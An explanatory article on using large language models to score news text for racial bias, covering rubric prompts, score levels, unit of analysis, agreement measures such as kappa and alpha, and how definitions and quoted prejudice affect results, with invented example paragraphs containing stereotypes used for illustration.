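# Using large language models to judge racial bias in news text: rubrics, score levels and reliability

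## What does it mean to have a language model judge news for racial bias?

Large language models are programs that are trained on very large collections of text and can follow written instructions. Researchers and campaign groups have begun to use them to judge whether news coverage is racially biased. A researcher gives the model a written description of what counts as bias, along with a paragraph or an article, and asks for a score. This costs little per text, so the method can cover collections too large for a team of people to read. In *Neutralizing the Narrative*, Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025) had models score 552,883 individual paragraphs of American crime reporting. In 2026, the Centre for Media Monitoring published a report on British coverage of Muslims that took a similar approach.

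### Racial bias in news

Researchers use the term "racial bias" in different ways. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of the research literature, uses it to mean the systematic disproportionate representation of ethnic groups, often minorities, in a particular context. *Intertwined Biases Across Social Media Spheres* (2024) uses it to mean text that describes racial groups negatively or positively. The difference matters in practice because a single text can contain such a description, whereas disproportionate representation is a property of a whole body of coverage.

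The best-known findings on disproportion come from American television. Dixon and Linz (2000), in *Overrepresentation and Underrepresentation of African Americans and Latinos as Lawbreakers*, sampled 116 local news programmes broadcast in Los Angeles in 1995 and 1996. Black people made up 37% of the perpetrators on screen but 21% of the people arrested in the same area, while Latinos made up 29% of the perpetrators on screen and 47% of those arrested. Dixon and Linz acknowledged that arrest figures may themselves reflect discrimination, which makes them a disputable basis for comparison. Dixon (2017), in *Good Guys Are Still Always in White?*, examined Los Angeles broadcasts from 2008 to 2012 and found that by then the news portrayed Black people as perpetrators about as often as the crime figures would suggest. However, White people were 35% of the homicide victims on television and 13%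 of those in crime reports, according to the summary in The Journalist's Resource's *Racial bias and news media reporting*.

Coverage can show groups in accurate proportions and still treat them differently. *Blacks in the News* (Entman, 1992) studied local television in Chicago and found that crime stories made Black suspects look more physically threatening than comparable white suspects. The stories showed police physically restraining 38% of accused Black people and 18% of accused white people. Stations also named 65% of white suspects but only 49% of Black suspects. Such differences contribute to stereotypes, which are fixed general beliefs about what members of a group are like.

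Much of the bias in written news comes from the choice of words. If one man hits another, a reporter can write that he "is punching" the other or that he "is aggressive", which judges his character rather than describing what he did. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* treats the habit of using the more abstract wording for some groups as a distinct form of bias. Nouns can be loaded too. In an example from *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025), one newspaper may call a protest a "riot" and another may call it a "peaceful demonstration". A writer can also introduce bias by leaving out something the reader needs. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) distinguishes 38 types of bias at the sentence level alone.

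A model that reads one paragraph at a time can detect a loaded word or a stereotype, but one paragraph is not enough to determine whether the outlet shows Black suspects more often than the crime figures warrant. The model can detect an omission only if it has other information about the event. Researchers interested in representation therefore tend to use the model for a different task. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias*, Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) collected 441,321 articles from the New York Times and Fox News and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to identify which racial group appeared as victim and which as perpetrator. The researchers then counted the results and drew their own conclusions about bias, without asking the model to judge whether any article was biased.

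### From human coders to an LLM judge

Long before language models, researchers studied questions like these through content analysis, which means sorting texts or broadcasts into categories according to written rules. These rules form a codebook, which defines each category and when the readers, known as coders, should assign it. Researchers also choose a unit of analysis, the piece of material that receives one label or score, such as a sentence, paragraph, headline or article. Dixon and Linz used both the crime story and the individual perpetrator as units. They trained ten undergraduates for about 30 hours and had them all code the same five programmes, so that the researchers could compare their answers.

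Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis*, recommend at least two coders, and preferably three, working independently. At least one should have had no part in writing the codebook. Coders practise on material from outside the study until they agree well enough to begin. If they still disagree on the study material, Lacy and colleagues advise picking one of their values at random, because a group discussion or a ruling by the codebook's author lets personal bias in. They regard the agreement check as a test of the codebook more than of the coders, because another team should be able to use the codebook and get the same results.

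An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or label a text against stated criteria. These criteria form the rubric, which serves as the codebook. It defines bias and describes each score level, or value the model may give. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, defines the coder in such a study as a specific model version together with its prompt and its sampling settings, which control how random the model's answers are. Changing any of these is in effect using a different coder.

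The most obvious advantage of using a model is its low cost. Haman found that several of the better cheap models could code 50,000 short posts for a few dollars. But human coders are trained, and they learn a good deal in conversation that never reaches the codebook, whereas a model has only the written instructions and the associations it absorbed from its training data. Vague rules therefore harm a model's coding even more than a person's. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave identical codebooks to 13 models and three human coders for 14 classification tasks from political science, none of them about racial bias. For one task, they rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and most of the recent models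 also agreed more with the humans. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

A language model may score the same paragraph differently on two runs, so researchers have to check its consistency much as they would a person's. Lacy and colleagues (2015) described coding text by computer as perfectly repeatable, which was fair for the word-counting programs of the time.

They also have to check it against reference labels, which are usually human labels for a sample of the same texts. Kuo and colleagues took the majority vote of five annotators per paragraph. Haman instead used labels on which three other models all agreed, then checked them by hand. Reference labels do not establish the truth about bias. Wang and colleagues argue that no such truth is generally available, and that readers who find an article biased are treating their own opinions as the neutral point.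 Nakamura and colleagues observe that when a model and a human disagree, either may be wrong, or the text and the rule may support both readings.

### What the task is not

A language model that judges news for racial bias reads texts that journalists wrote, and its results are supposed to describe the journalism. This is easily confused with auditing a model, where researchers write the texts themselves to test whether the model is racially biased. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), for example, tested eleven models on pairs of matched transcripts of calls to the police. One transcript in each pair described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race, and the study compared the urgency the models assigned to them. Three of the five scenarios showed no overall effect. A judge's own bias still matters, because its results describe the journalism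 only to the extent that this bias doesn't affect them.

Hate speech is narrower than racial bias. *Introducing MBIB* (2023), a collection of test data for detecting media bias, treats the two as separate tasks and defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred of a group or aims to degrade, humiliate or offend. A soberly written crime report can rely on a stereotype without doing any of these things, and a hate-speech filter would miss it. Political slant also differs from racial bias. Wang and colleagues have a model place articles on a scale between Democratic and Republican viewpoints, but an article in the middle of that scale may still describe Black and white suspects in different terms.

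### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is exact match, the percentage of texts on which two raters give the same score. It is misleading when most texts fall into one category. Suppose 5 of 100 paragraphs are biased according to the reference labels, so the base rate of bias is 5%. A judge that always answers "no bias" would have an exact match of 95% with the labels, even though it misses all 5 biased paragraphs.

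Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of agreement. Pe is the share expected if each rater used each score as often as before but assigned it regardless of the text. To calculate Pe, one multiplies the two raters' shares for each score and adds the products. In the example, "no bias" makes up 100% of the judge's scores and 95% of the reference labels, so Pe = (1.00 × 0.95) + (0 × 0.05) = 0.95. Po is also 0.95. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0, which means agreement is no better than chance.

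Suppose another judge finds four of the five biased paragraphs and wrongly flags four others. It disagrees with the labels on five paragraphs, so its exact match is again 95%. But Pe is now (0.92 × 0.95) + (0.08 × 0.05) = 0.878, and kappa is 0.59.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form as:

α = 1 − Do / De

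Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance from all the raters' pooled scores. For the judge that always answers "no bias", Do is 0.05 and De is about 0.049, so alpha is −0.02, slightly worse than chance. The judge that finds four of the five biased paragraphs has an alpha of 0.59, the same as its kappa. Krippendorff suggests relying on data with an alpha above 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8.

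Kappa in its basic form handles two raters and unordered categories. Alpha can be calculated with any number of raters and with missing scores. It can also take account of order, so that a 0 against a 2 counts as a worse disagreement than a 0 against a 1. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, describe five people who rated 40 newspaper articles on a scale from 0 to 3. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation used the order of the scale and 0.48 when it ignored it, because most of the scores that differed were only one step apart.

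Some researchers object to using kappa and alpha for rare categories, because competent coders can get a low alpha after only a few mistakes. In four of the tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and the human coders agreed on more than 85% of texts but had an alpha below 0.45. Dixon and Linz declined to use kappa or alpha for this reason and chose an index called Ir. Lacy and colleagues recommend another, Gwet's AC1, when simple agreement is high and alpha is low. Both alternatives are risky for an LLM judge that is supposed to find rare cases of bias. The judge that always answers "no bias" scores 0.95 on both indexes. The judge that finds four of the five biased paragraphs scores 0.95 on Ir and 0.94 on AC1. Krippendorff has proposed a better remedy, which is to make sure the test sample contains enough of the rare category.

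Some studies report correlation instead. Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are the two raters' scores for the same text, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Correlation does not require the scores to be equal. If the reference labels for four paragraphs are 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the judge gives 1, 1, 2 and 2, r is a perfect 1 although the exact match is zero. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of how closely LLM judges resemble human raters, therefore uses correlation only as a first filter. Models that pass it must then come close to the kappa of 0.80 that the human raters reached with one another.

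## What does a racial-bias rubric prompt contain?

Besides the definition of bias and the score levels, a rubric prompt can contain instructions, such as to quote the biased sentences or explain the score. Kuo and colleagues reproduce their whole prompt in an appendix, so readers can see how its wording may have affected the published scores for American crime news.

### The seven steps

The model receives one paragraph of news and seven numbered instructions. Here is an invented paragraph to try them on:

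> Police arrested a 22-year-old man on Tuesday night after a robbery at a gas station on Alder Street. The suspect, a Somali refugee, took about $300 from the register and fled on foot. Young men from the city's Somali community have little respect for the law, and shopkeepers are tired of it. Officers recovered the money an hour later.

Step 1 is to name the main topic in one or two words. "Robbery" would do here.

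In step 2 the model decides whether the writing style or the narrative shows bias against certain racial or religious groups, and must answer "yes" or "no". Kuo and colleagues list African Americans, Latinos, Asians, Muslims, immigrants, Native Americans, refugees, Middle Eastern people and minorities as examples, plus any other marginalised racial groups the model can identify. The invented paragraph claims that young Somali men in general don't respect the law, so the answer should be "yes".

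Step 3 is the score, from 0 to 2. The rubric describes the levels roughly as follows:

- **Level 0:** negligible bias or none. The text represents racial groups in a balanced way, treats all of them fairly, uses neutral language and avoids stereotypes.
- **Level 1:** moderate bias. The text contains subtle stereotypes, generalisations about racial groups or imbalanced representation, but no openly discriminatory language.
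- **Level 2:** extreme bias. The text shows explicit racial prejudice, uses derogatory language, promotes harmful stereotypes or makes clearly discriminatory statements about racial groups.

The invented paragraph generalises about a group without using a slur, which fits level 1. The generalisation arguably also promotes a harmful stereotype, which would make it level 2.

In step 4, the model copies every biased sentence word for word and puts an "&" between sentences. The claim about young Somali men clearly belongs here. The sentence that calls the suspect a Somali refugee could also be included because his background has no bearing on the robbery, but the case for it is weaker.

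In step 5, the model gives a brief justification for each sentence, which should point to things like stereotypical terms, exclusionary language or tone. In step 6, it sums up the reason for the bias in fewer than five words, and in step 7, it explains how it would rewrite the biased sentence.

A note after the seven steps restricts the task to race-related bias in crime. If the model finds any other kind of bias, it should ignore it and report none. The model then returns everything as JSON, a text format with named fields that a computer program can read. This is an invented answer for the invented paragraph:

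```
{
  "Main Topic": "Robbery",
  "Bias Detected": "yes",
  "Bias Score": "1",
  "Biased Sentences": "The suspect, a Somali refugee, took about $300 from the register and fled on foot. & Young men from the city's Somali community have little respect for the law, and shopkeepers are tired of it.",
  "Bias Justification": "Mentions a background that has no bearing on the robbery & Presents disrespect for the law as a trait of young Somali men",
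  "Bias Summary": "Stereotypes Somali men",
  "Bias Removal": "Leave out the suspect's background and delete the claim about young Somali men"
}
```

The "&" is an unreliable separator. If the robbery had happened at a shop called Smith & Sons, a program that splits the field at every "&" would cut the sentence in two. Using JSON's own list notation would avoid the problem.

### Instructions that conflict

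The prompt doesn't tie the yes/no answer to the score, so a model can answer "no" and then give a 1. Kuo and colleagues used the score to choose which paragraphs to rewrite, so they would have treated such a paragraph as biased.

Hoxha and Qirici (2026), in *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, measured how often this kind of contradiction occurs in a related task. They had Google's Gemma 4 label Albanian news articles as positive, neutral or negative and also score them from −1 to 1. The label and the score contradicted each other in 8.53% of cases. Adding a rule to the prompt about which scores went with which label eliminated the contradictions, but the share of articles that received a label fell from 51.75% to 37.20%, and the job took twice as long. Hoxha and Qirici went back to the simpler prompt and suggested fixing the contradictions afterwards. For racial bias, it is easier to drop the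 yes/no question and treat any score above 0 as a "yes".

The yes/no question may also push the model towards answering "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) took questions about legal texts that offered two named options, such as "valid" or "void", and reworded them as yes/no questions. In English, all five models then chose the option that corresponded to "no" 31% to 203% more often. The increase was 70% for GPT-4o, which Kuo and colleagues also tested among their six models. When Braun reversed the questions so that "no" meant the opposite, four of the five models still gave more "no" answers than the neutral wording would predict. Because each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, a "no" in step 2 could pull down the score in step 3. Legal clauses are very different from crime reports, though, so the size of any such effect in news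 is unknown.

The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Kuo and colleagues have the model give a score before it quotes or explains anything, whereas the judge prompt in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) puts the explanation first.

Another difficulty is that level 0 requires balanced representation, which one paragraph can rarely show. The opening sentence of the invented story mentions no racial group, so it doesn't literally meet the description of level 0, although any higher score would be absurd. A plain report that police arrested a Black man mentions only one group, which could count as the "imbalanced representation" of level 1. In the published results, only 1.5% to 3.4% of the coverage in any year counted as biased, so the model evidently didn't apply this wording literally and used some other standard for level 0 that isn't in the prompt.

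The prompt's instructions about Muslims conflict more seriously. Step 2 includes Muslims in its list of racial and religious groups, but the level descriptions mention only racial groups, and the final note excludes bias unrelated to race. If the invented paragraph made its claim about "young Muslim men" and never mentioned Somalis or refugees, one model might report bias based on the list, while another might report none based on the note, and both would have followed the prompt. An outlet that often stereotypes Muslims could then look better or worse depending on which model scored it. People disagree about whether hostility to Muslims is a form of racism, but a rubric has to specify whether it counts as racial bias.

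### What the prompt leaves out

All the groups listed are marginalised, which fits the research on over-representation in crime news that Kuo and colleagues cite. But it is unclear how to score a paragraph that stereotypes white people, because step 2 doesn't cover it while the level descriptions refer to racial groups in general. Step 2 also covers only bias *against* a group, so it leaves out favouritism, such as a reporter dwelling on a white suspect's promising future but never doing so for Black suspects. The instruction to include other groups "you can think of" adds some uncertainty, since different models may add different groups.

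The answer has no field for the group the bias targets, so researchers would have to use the justifications to count how many flagged paragraphs concern Black people and how many concern Muslims. Kuo and colleagues leave for future work the question of which groups suffer most from biased language.

*Does Welsh Media Need a Review?* (Parry-Jones, 2026), a study of how a Welsh news site covers political parties, shows how much it can matter to check the target of biased language. A small classifier first flagged passages that mentioned a party and contained biased language, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether the bias was about that party. In the sentence "Plaid criticised the devastating policy", for example, Plaid Cymru is the critic, and "devastating" describes the policy. Without this second check, 33.4% of the biased mentions would have counted against or in favour of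 the wrong party. Similarly, in crime news, a paragraph about a Black campaigner who condemns racist policing contains race, crime and angry language, but it may show no bias against Black people.

The last four steps are written as if the text is always biased. The model has to extract the biased sentences, justify calling them biased, summarise the bias and explain how to remove it, but the prompt contains no instructions for filling in these fields when there is no bias. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), which tested whether models could find passages in news articles that exploit readers' mental shortcuts, including stereotypes, handled this better. Its prompt tells the model to answer "NONE" and return an empty list if it finds nothing, and requires the list of biases to match the quoted evidence exactly.

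Neither rule worked perfectly. In the worst case, the list didn't match the evidence in 12 of 150 answers from Claude Opus 4.8. An explicit way to answer "none" is easy to include, but it evidently doesn't stop models from flagging too much. On average, the models found an undue emphasis on the negative in 39 of the 50 articles, compared with 23 in the reference labels. All six models flagged a plain report of a death toll in an article with no such bias.

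The request for a rewrite seems unnecessary, because Kuo and colleagues later did the rewriting with three separate prompts, which all start from the full paragraph and don't mention the suggestion from step 7. Two of these prompts have detailed rules for biased quotations, such as paraphrasing them. The detection prompt has no rule for quotations, although Kuo and colleagues write that they treat biased quotes as biased language. If the claim about young Somali men had been a quote from a shopkeeper, the model would have had no instruction on whether to count it.

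The prompt also differs from the paper's description of it. According to the main text, the models looked for loaded language, selective framing, emotional appeals and the omission of critical information. The prompt mentions none of these. It covers stereotypes, representation and discriminatory language, and only where they relate to race. A news report that calls a fraudster "a greedy monster" uses loaded language but should score 0 under this prompt. The paper's charts of "biased language" in crime news therefore cover much less than the label suggests. A reader who skipped the appendix could easily take a low score to mean that an outlet reports crime neutrally.

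### A simpler prompt with seven labels

Shah, Shah and Attar (2025), in *Decoding News Bias*, instead gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the title and body of a whole article and had it mark seven kinds of bias as present (1) or absent (0): political, gender, entity (favouritism or undue criticism toward a person or organisation), racial, religious, regional and sensational. The model returns only seven short lines. For the invented paragraph, the line for racial bias should be 1 and most of the others should be 0. A researcher would learn that there was a problem with race but not which sentence caused it.

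This was enough for their purpose, which was to label 9,790 articles cheaply and train smaller classifiers on the labels. The whole job took about six hours. But the lack of evidence made errors harder to understand. When Shah and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand, they found that the model had attributed religious bias to a report about people who drowned during a religious ritual and to a story about bomb threats to railway stations and religious sites. They suspect that religious keywords triggered the label, but the output can't confirm this.

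Separate labels for race and religion avoid the conflict over Muslims in the crime-news prompt. If an article is hostile to Islam, the model can mark religious bias and leave racial bias at 0. But the labels' definitions are very short. Racial bias is commentary that unfairly singles out an ethnicity, race or culture, and religious bias is favouritism or criticism aimed at a religion. The body of the paper defines religious bias more carefully, requiring the criticism to be unfair and also covering a religion's followers. This prompt omits both points. A fair report on a church's mishandling of abuse complaints could therefore count as biased, and it is unclear whether a stereotype about Muslims as people would count.

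The prompt's wording has other flaws. The model must classify each bias "according to severity" but can only give a score of 0 or 1. The paper's description of the prompt lists nine kinds of bias, including rumour and inconsistent content, but neither of these is in the prompt.

Asking for seven labels at once is probably not a problem in itself. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models code 3,962 tweets and varied the number of questions in each prompt. For seven of the eight models, asking up to ten questions together lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points compared with asking one at a time. Accuracy fell further with 25 questions, but not when the researchers padded a four-question prompt to the same length. This is somewhat reassuring for the seven steps of the crime-news prompt too, but several of those steps involve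 writing, each depends on the one before, and news articles are much longer than tweets.

More labels create more chances for a false alarm. Suppose each of the seven labels is wrong for 5% of unbiased articles and these errors are independent. The chance that an unbiased article gets at least one label is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. In the study, 4,886 of the 9,790 articles received at least one. Some of these labels must reflect real bias, since Shah and colleagues chose subjects where they expected to find it, but a count of articles with "any bias" will always be more inflated than a count for one label.

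### Choosing the unit of analysis

The two prompts also differ in how much text receives one score. Kuo and colleagues split more than 30,000 articles into paragraphs, about 18 per article. A person can check a paragraph's score in a few seconds, with little doubt about which passage it refers to.

The disadvantage is that the model doesn't see the rest of the article. If the first paragraph of a story says that a suspect is Somali and the fifth says that "men like him never learn", a judge that reads only the fifth can't tell whether the remark is about Somalis or repeat offenders. *HierBias* (Li, Yan and Dong, 2026) similarly argues that a sentence which simply describes an event may be biased only because of what the article omits elsewhere. Its classifier reads each sentence together with the others, and it did slightly better than an earlier one that reads sentences separately.

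More context can also change how much bias a system detects. Parry-Jones gave the classifier only the sentence that mentioned a party, then added one sentence on each side, then two. The rate of detected bias rose as the passage got longer. Some of the extra detections may have been false positives, since a longer passage also contains more words that could trigger them. Parry-Jones chose one sentence on each side, partly to keep costs down.

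Scoring a whole article gives the judge the most context, but a single score is hard to interpret. If one sentence in a long, otherwise careful article contains a stereotype, a judge limited to 0 or 1 must either label the whole article biased or ignore the sentence. Wang and colleagues code individual sentences and also classify each article by topic, tone and political lean.

The prompt can also include the entire article and ask the model to score every paragraph in one answer. Pipal and colleagues found that six of their eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy when they coded 100 tweets at a time instead of one. An article with 18 paragraphs is well within that number, but the result would need testing on texts longer than tweets.

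The unit also affects the reported rate of bias. If 100 articles have 18 paragraphs each, and 20 of the articles contain exactly one biased paragraph, then 20% of the articles contain bias but only 1.1% of the paragraphs do (20 of 1,800). Both figures are correct, and a campaigner and an editor might prefer different ones.

Kuo and colleagues are not consistent about whether their figures count articles or paragraphs. One table gives the yearly share of articles with biased language as 1.5% to 3.4%, and another gives very similar shares for paragraphs. A third counts 4,666 articles with biased language about crimes in particular states, which would be about 15% of the collection. Some articles may appear under more than one state, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

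### The purpose of each component

Kuo and colleagues say they wanted evidence and justifications so that human evaluators could follow the model's reasoning. The other purposes in this table are probable ones, inferred from how researchers use the answers.

| Component | Purpose | Kuo and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Lets researchers sort texts or remove irrelevant ones | One or two words | None |
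| Definition | Settles what counts as bias | Bias against racial or religious groups, later restricted to race | One line for each of seven kinds |
| List of groups | Tells the model whose treatment to examine | Marginalised groups | None |
| Yes/no decision | Allows a simple count of biased texts | One answer, separate from the score | 0 or 1 for each kind |
| Level descriptions | Separate mild bias from severe bias | Three levels | None |
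| Evidence | Lets a person check the score against the text | Full sentences | None |
| Justification | Gives a reason that a person can dispute | One per sentence | None |
| Summary | Helps researchers group similar cases | Fewer than five words | None |
| Rewrite | Suggests a correction | A brief explanation | None |
| Output format | Lets a program collect the answers | JSON | Seven labelled lines |

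Models can fail to follow the output format a prompt specifies. Fettach and De Bie also had their models answer in JSON, and between 10% and 13% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were unusable, mostly because they lacked the required fields. Such failures were rare for the other models. Fettach and De Bie counted unusable answers as finding nothing. A study of news bias that did the same would make the coverage look less biased than the model's usable answers suggest.

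The level descriptions matter most, because they should make a 1 mean the same thing in every paragraph. (The Centre for Media Monitoring's report on British coverage uses a checklist of five indicators instead.) But a model may not follow the descriptions closely. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attaching definitions to the wrong labels. One task was to sort news reports of protests into categories such as "rally" and "march". Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the new definitions for only 10.75% of the reports and kept to the original labels for 55.80%. This is a harsh test, since a human reader might also suspect a mistake if the definition of a march appeared under "rally". Still, it raises the possibility that a judge responds more to the words "moderate" and "extreme" in the crime-news rubric than to the descriptions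 that follow them.

Definitions do matter, however. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) reports that people rated the same 300 articles differently depending on which of three standard definitions of biased language they received, and that the ratings of four language models shifted 1.3 to 4 times as much. The wording of a rubric can therefore change the scores considerably without making the model apply the standard the researcher intended.

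Neither prompt includes examples, which could help with this. Fettach and De Bie's codebook for human annotators has a positive and a negative example for every kind of bias. For stereotyping, the positive example is the claim that migrants don't value education because of their culture, and the negative example is the statement that children from poor households face barriers in education whatever their background. The codebook also specifies that a properly qualified statistic about a group is not a stereotype. A crime rubric might similarly contrast the claim about young Somali men with a sentence that gives the number of robbery arrests by nationality and explains where the figures come from.

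Fettach and De Bie gave the models only one-line definitions, so their study doesn't show whether the full codebook would have helped. They did test adding whole articles with the correct annotations, and measured the results with F1, which combines the share of a model's findings that are correct with the share of real cases that it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Without examples, the six models scored between 0.45 and 0.62 at identifying which biases an article contained. With ten annotated articles, they scored between 0.64 and 0.69, close to the 0.745 that the two human annotators reached with each other. Mishra and colleagues found that examples similar to the text generally improved a model's labels, while examples chosen at random made them worse in all 12 comparisons.

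## What counts as racial bias, and who decides?

A language model can follow its rubric perfectly and still produce scores that many readers would reject. A different definition of racial bias could produce different scores, and people who share a definition often disagree about whether a text meets it. A study's results therefore depend on its definition and on the readers who supply its reference labels.

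### How much the definition changes the score

In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues tested four categories of bias: linguistic, gender, political and context bias (slant in the information an article includes or omits). For each category, they took three definitions from different research traditions and wrote a short and a long version of each, making 24 in total. 354 US residents each read six of 300 news articles and rated their agreement that the article contained each kind of bias, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Each participant was randomly assigned one definition per category and used it for all six articles. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B) rated all 300 articles under all 24 definitions.

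The definition affected people's ratings most for linguistic bias. Ratings averaged 3.77 among participants whose definition was about loaded word choice, such as writing that police "crushed a mob" when they dispersed a crowd. The average was 3.40 with a definition about grammar that hides who is responsible for an action, and 2.97 with one about demeaning labels for people, such as "junkies". The middle of the scale is 3.5, so participants on average leaned towards finding bias under the first definition and towards finding none under the other two.

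The long definitions explained the same idea in more detail and gave three examples instead of one, but this made little difference. The average changed significantly only for linguistic bias, from 3.24 with short definitions to 3.50 with long ones, and agreement among participants was only slightly higher with the long versions. Nakamura and colleagues' rewritten codebook more than doubled human agreement on one task, but it added rules for mixed cases, which Wessel and colleagues deliberately kept out of their long definitions. A rubric probably benefits more from rules that settle unclear cases than from a longer explanation of the same idea.

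The table shows how well people agreed when they had the same definition, and how much the average rating differed between the two definitions that were furthest apart. The differences are in points on the six-point scale.

| Category | Agreement among people with the same definition (alpha) | Largest gap, people | Largest gap, the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.08 to 1.47 |
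| Gender | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.06 to 0.96 |
| Political | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.37 to 0.76 |
| Context | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.71 to 0.78 |

(The 0.84 for linguistic bias is slightly more than the difference between the averages of 3.77 and 2.97. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

The models' gaps were generally 1.3 to 4 times as large as those of the human participants. The exception was Llama, which rated almost every article close to 1 for gender bias whatever the definition. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people have a general idea of bias that partly overrides the definition they are given, while models follow the wording more literally. If so, a model is more useful than a person when the researcher has chosen exactly the right definition, but a poor definition will also distort the model's scores more.

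Overall, agreement among people given the same definition had an alpha of 0.39, far below the 0.667 that Krippendorff suggests even for tentative conclusions. The experiment therefore shows how a definition shifts the average of many ratings, but it doesn't establish the correct rating for any one article. In the most extreme cases, changing the definition moved an article's rating by five points, the full length of the scale. For every category except context bias, the definition mattered most for articles in the middle of the scale. In crime news, the comparable texts are probably those with subtle stereotypes, which a rubric most needs to handle consistently.

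GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.82, but with people's ratings at only 0.26 to 0.51. Part of this gap arises because people disagreed so much with one another that no judge could have matched them closely. But the models also gave lower ratings on average, between 2.09 and 2.45 compared with 3.11 for people, so two models can evidently agree with each other while applying a different standard from human readers.

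Wessel and colleagues did not test racial bias, and they leave open whether their findings extend to it. They probably do, since the three definitions of gender bias all have racial counterparts. The first is about who appears as an expert or main actor, the second is about stereotyped traits, and the third is about irrelevant personal details. An article on policing might quote four white criminologists and one Black resident, who says he is afraid to walk home. A reader using the first definition would probably find racial bias in it, but a reader using either of the other two probably would not.

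Under a definition based on representation, coverage can also be biased even when every sentence is fair. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 95.4% of the Fox News articles on terrorism concerned Middle Eastern people or groups. More than 60% of the outlet's articles on disease were associated with Asian people, compared with 34.7% in the New York Times. The rubric for crime news combines representation, stereotypes and derogatory language in one score, so its users can't tell which of these led to a model's score. Wessel and colleagues recommend using at least two clearly different definitions and publishing how much the results vary, which would take little work with a model.

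### Prejudice that an article reports

News articles often contain racist statements because someone made them and the public should know. Reported bias is prejudice that belongs to a person or event the article describes or quotes, and not to the article's own wording. Here is an invented example:

> Councillor Mark Hale told Tuesday's meeting that "Somali families raise thieves". Two colleagues called the remark racist and walked out. Police say the town's Somali residents commit no more robberies than anyone else.

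Another newspaper might write about the same meeting like this:

This passage is an example of racially biased news text:

> Somali families raise thieves, as the robbery on Alder Street proved again. Councillor Mark Hale said so at Tuesday's meeting, and two of his colleagues walked out because they couldn't bear to hear the truth.

Both paragraphs contain the same four racist words. The first newspaper attributes them to the councillor, reports the objections and gives a fact that contradicts him. The second makes the claim itself. If a rubric covers only the newspaper's own wording, the first paragraph should get a 0 and the second a 2. If it covers all the language in the text, both could get a 2, because both contain explicit racial prejudice.

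Kuo and colleagues draw this distinction by calling the author's own biased language "endogenous" and biased language from quotations, citations and paraphrased material "exogenous". They acknowledge that exogenous bias may come from the events a journalist covers rather than from the journalist's or publisher's choice of words. They still count both kinds, because they imagine their tool being used by people who are sensitive to any biased language. Such a reader may well want a warning before the first paragraph about the councillor.

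This is a good reason to count quotations in a browser extension, but Kuo and colleagues also use the scores to describe how biased news coverage is. Counting quotations can then make a newspaper that investigates racism look more biased than one that ignores it, because it will quote more racists. The number of flagged articles about crime in Missouri rose from 0 in 2013 to 120 in 2014, when police killed Michael Brown in Ferguson and protests followed. Some of this increase may come from reporters' prejudice and some from accurate reports of what angry people said about race, but the published figures don't separate the two.

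The study's rewriting experiment suggests that quoted material contributed to many of the extreme bias scores but few of the moderate ones. The first of the three rewriting prompts has no rule for quotations. The second is almost identical but adds instructions to paraphrase biased quotes and headlines. Among paragraphs with extreme bias, human annotators found no remaining bias in 32.1% after the first prompt and 44.2% after the second. For paragraphs with moderate bias, the figures were 55.2% and 55.4%. GPT-4o mini's judgments of the same rewrites showed no such improvement for extreme bias, with figures of 74.4% and 72.0%.

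The third rewriting prompt shows a danger of treating reported racism as a flaw in the text. It tells the model to write that someone "made inappropriate comments" instead of reporting that he used racial slurs against a particular group, and to focus on actions rather than motives when the motives involve bias. A report of a racist assault rewritten this way might omit that the attack was racist, which is probably the most important thing about it.

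The opposite rule, to ignore everything inside quotation marks, would also miss a lot. *In Plain Sight* (2019) examined both biased wording and informational bias, which comes from the facts and statements a journalist includes. It found 48.7% of the informational bias inside quotations and concluded that news outlets choose opinionated quotes as a subtle substitute for stating their own views. If the first paragraph about the councillor ended after his remark, with no objection or police figures, the newspaper would have published a racist claim unchallenged, even though it had written nothing racist itself.

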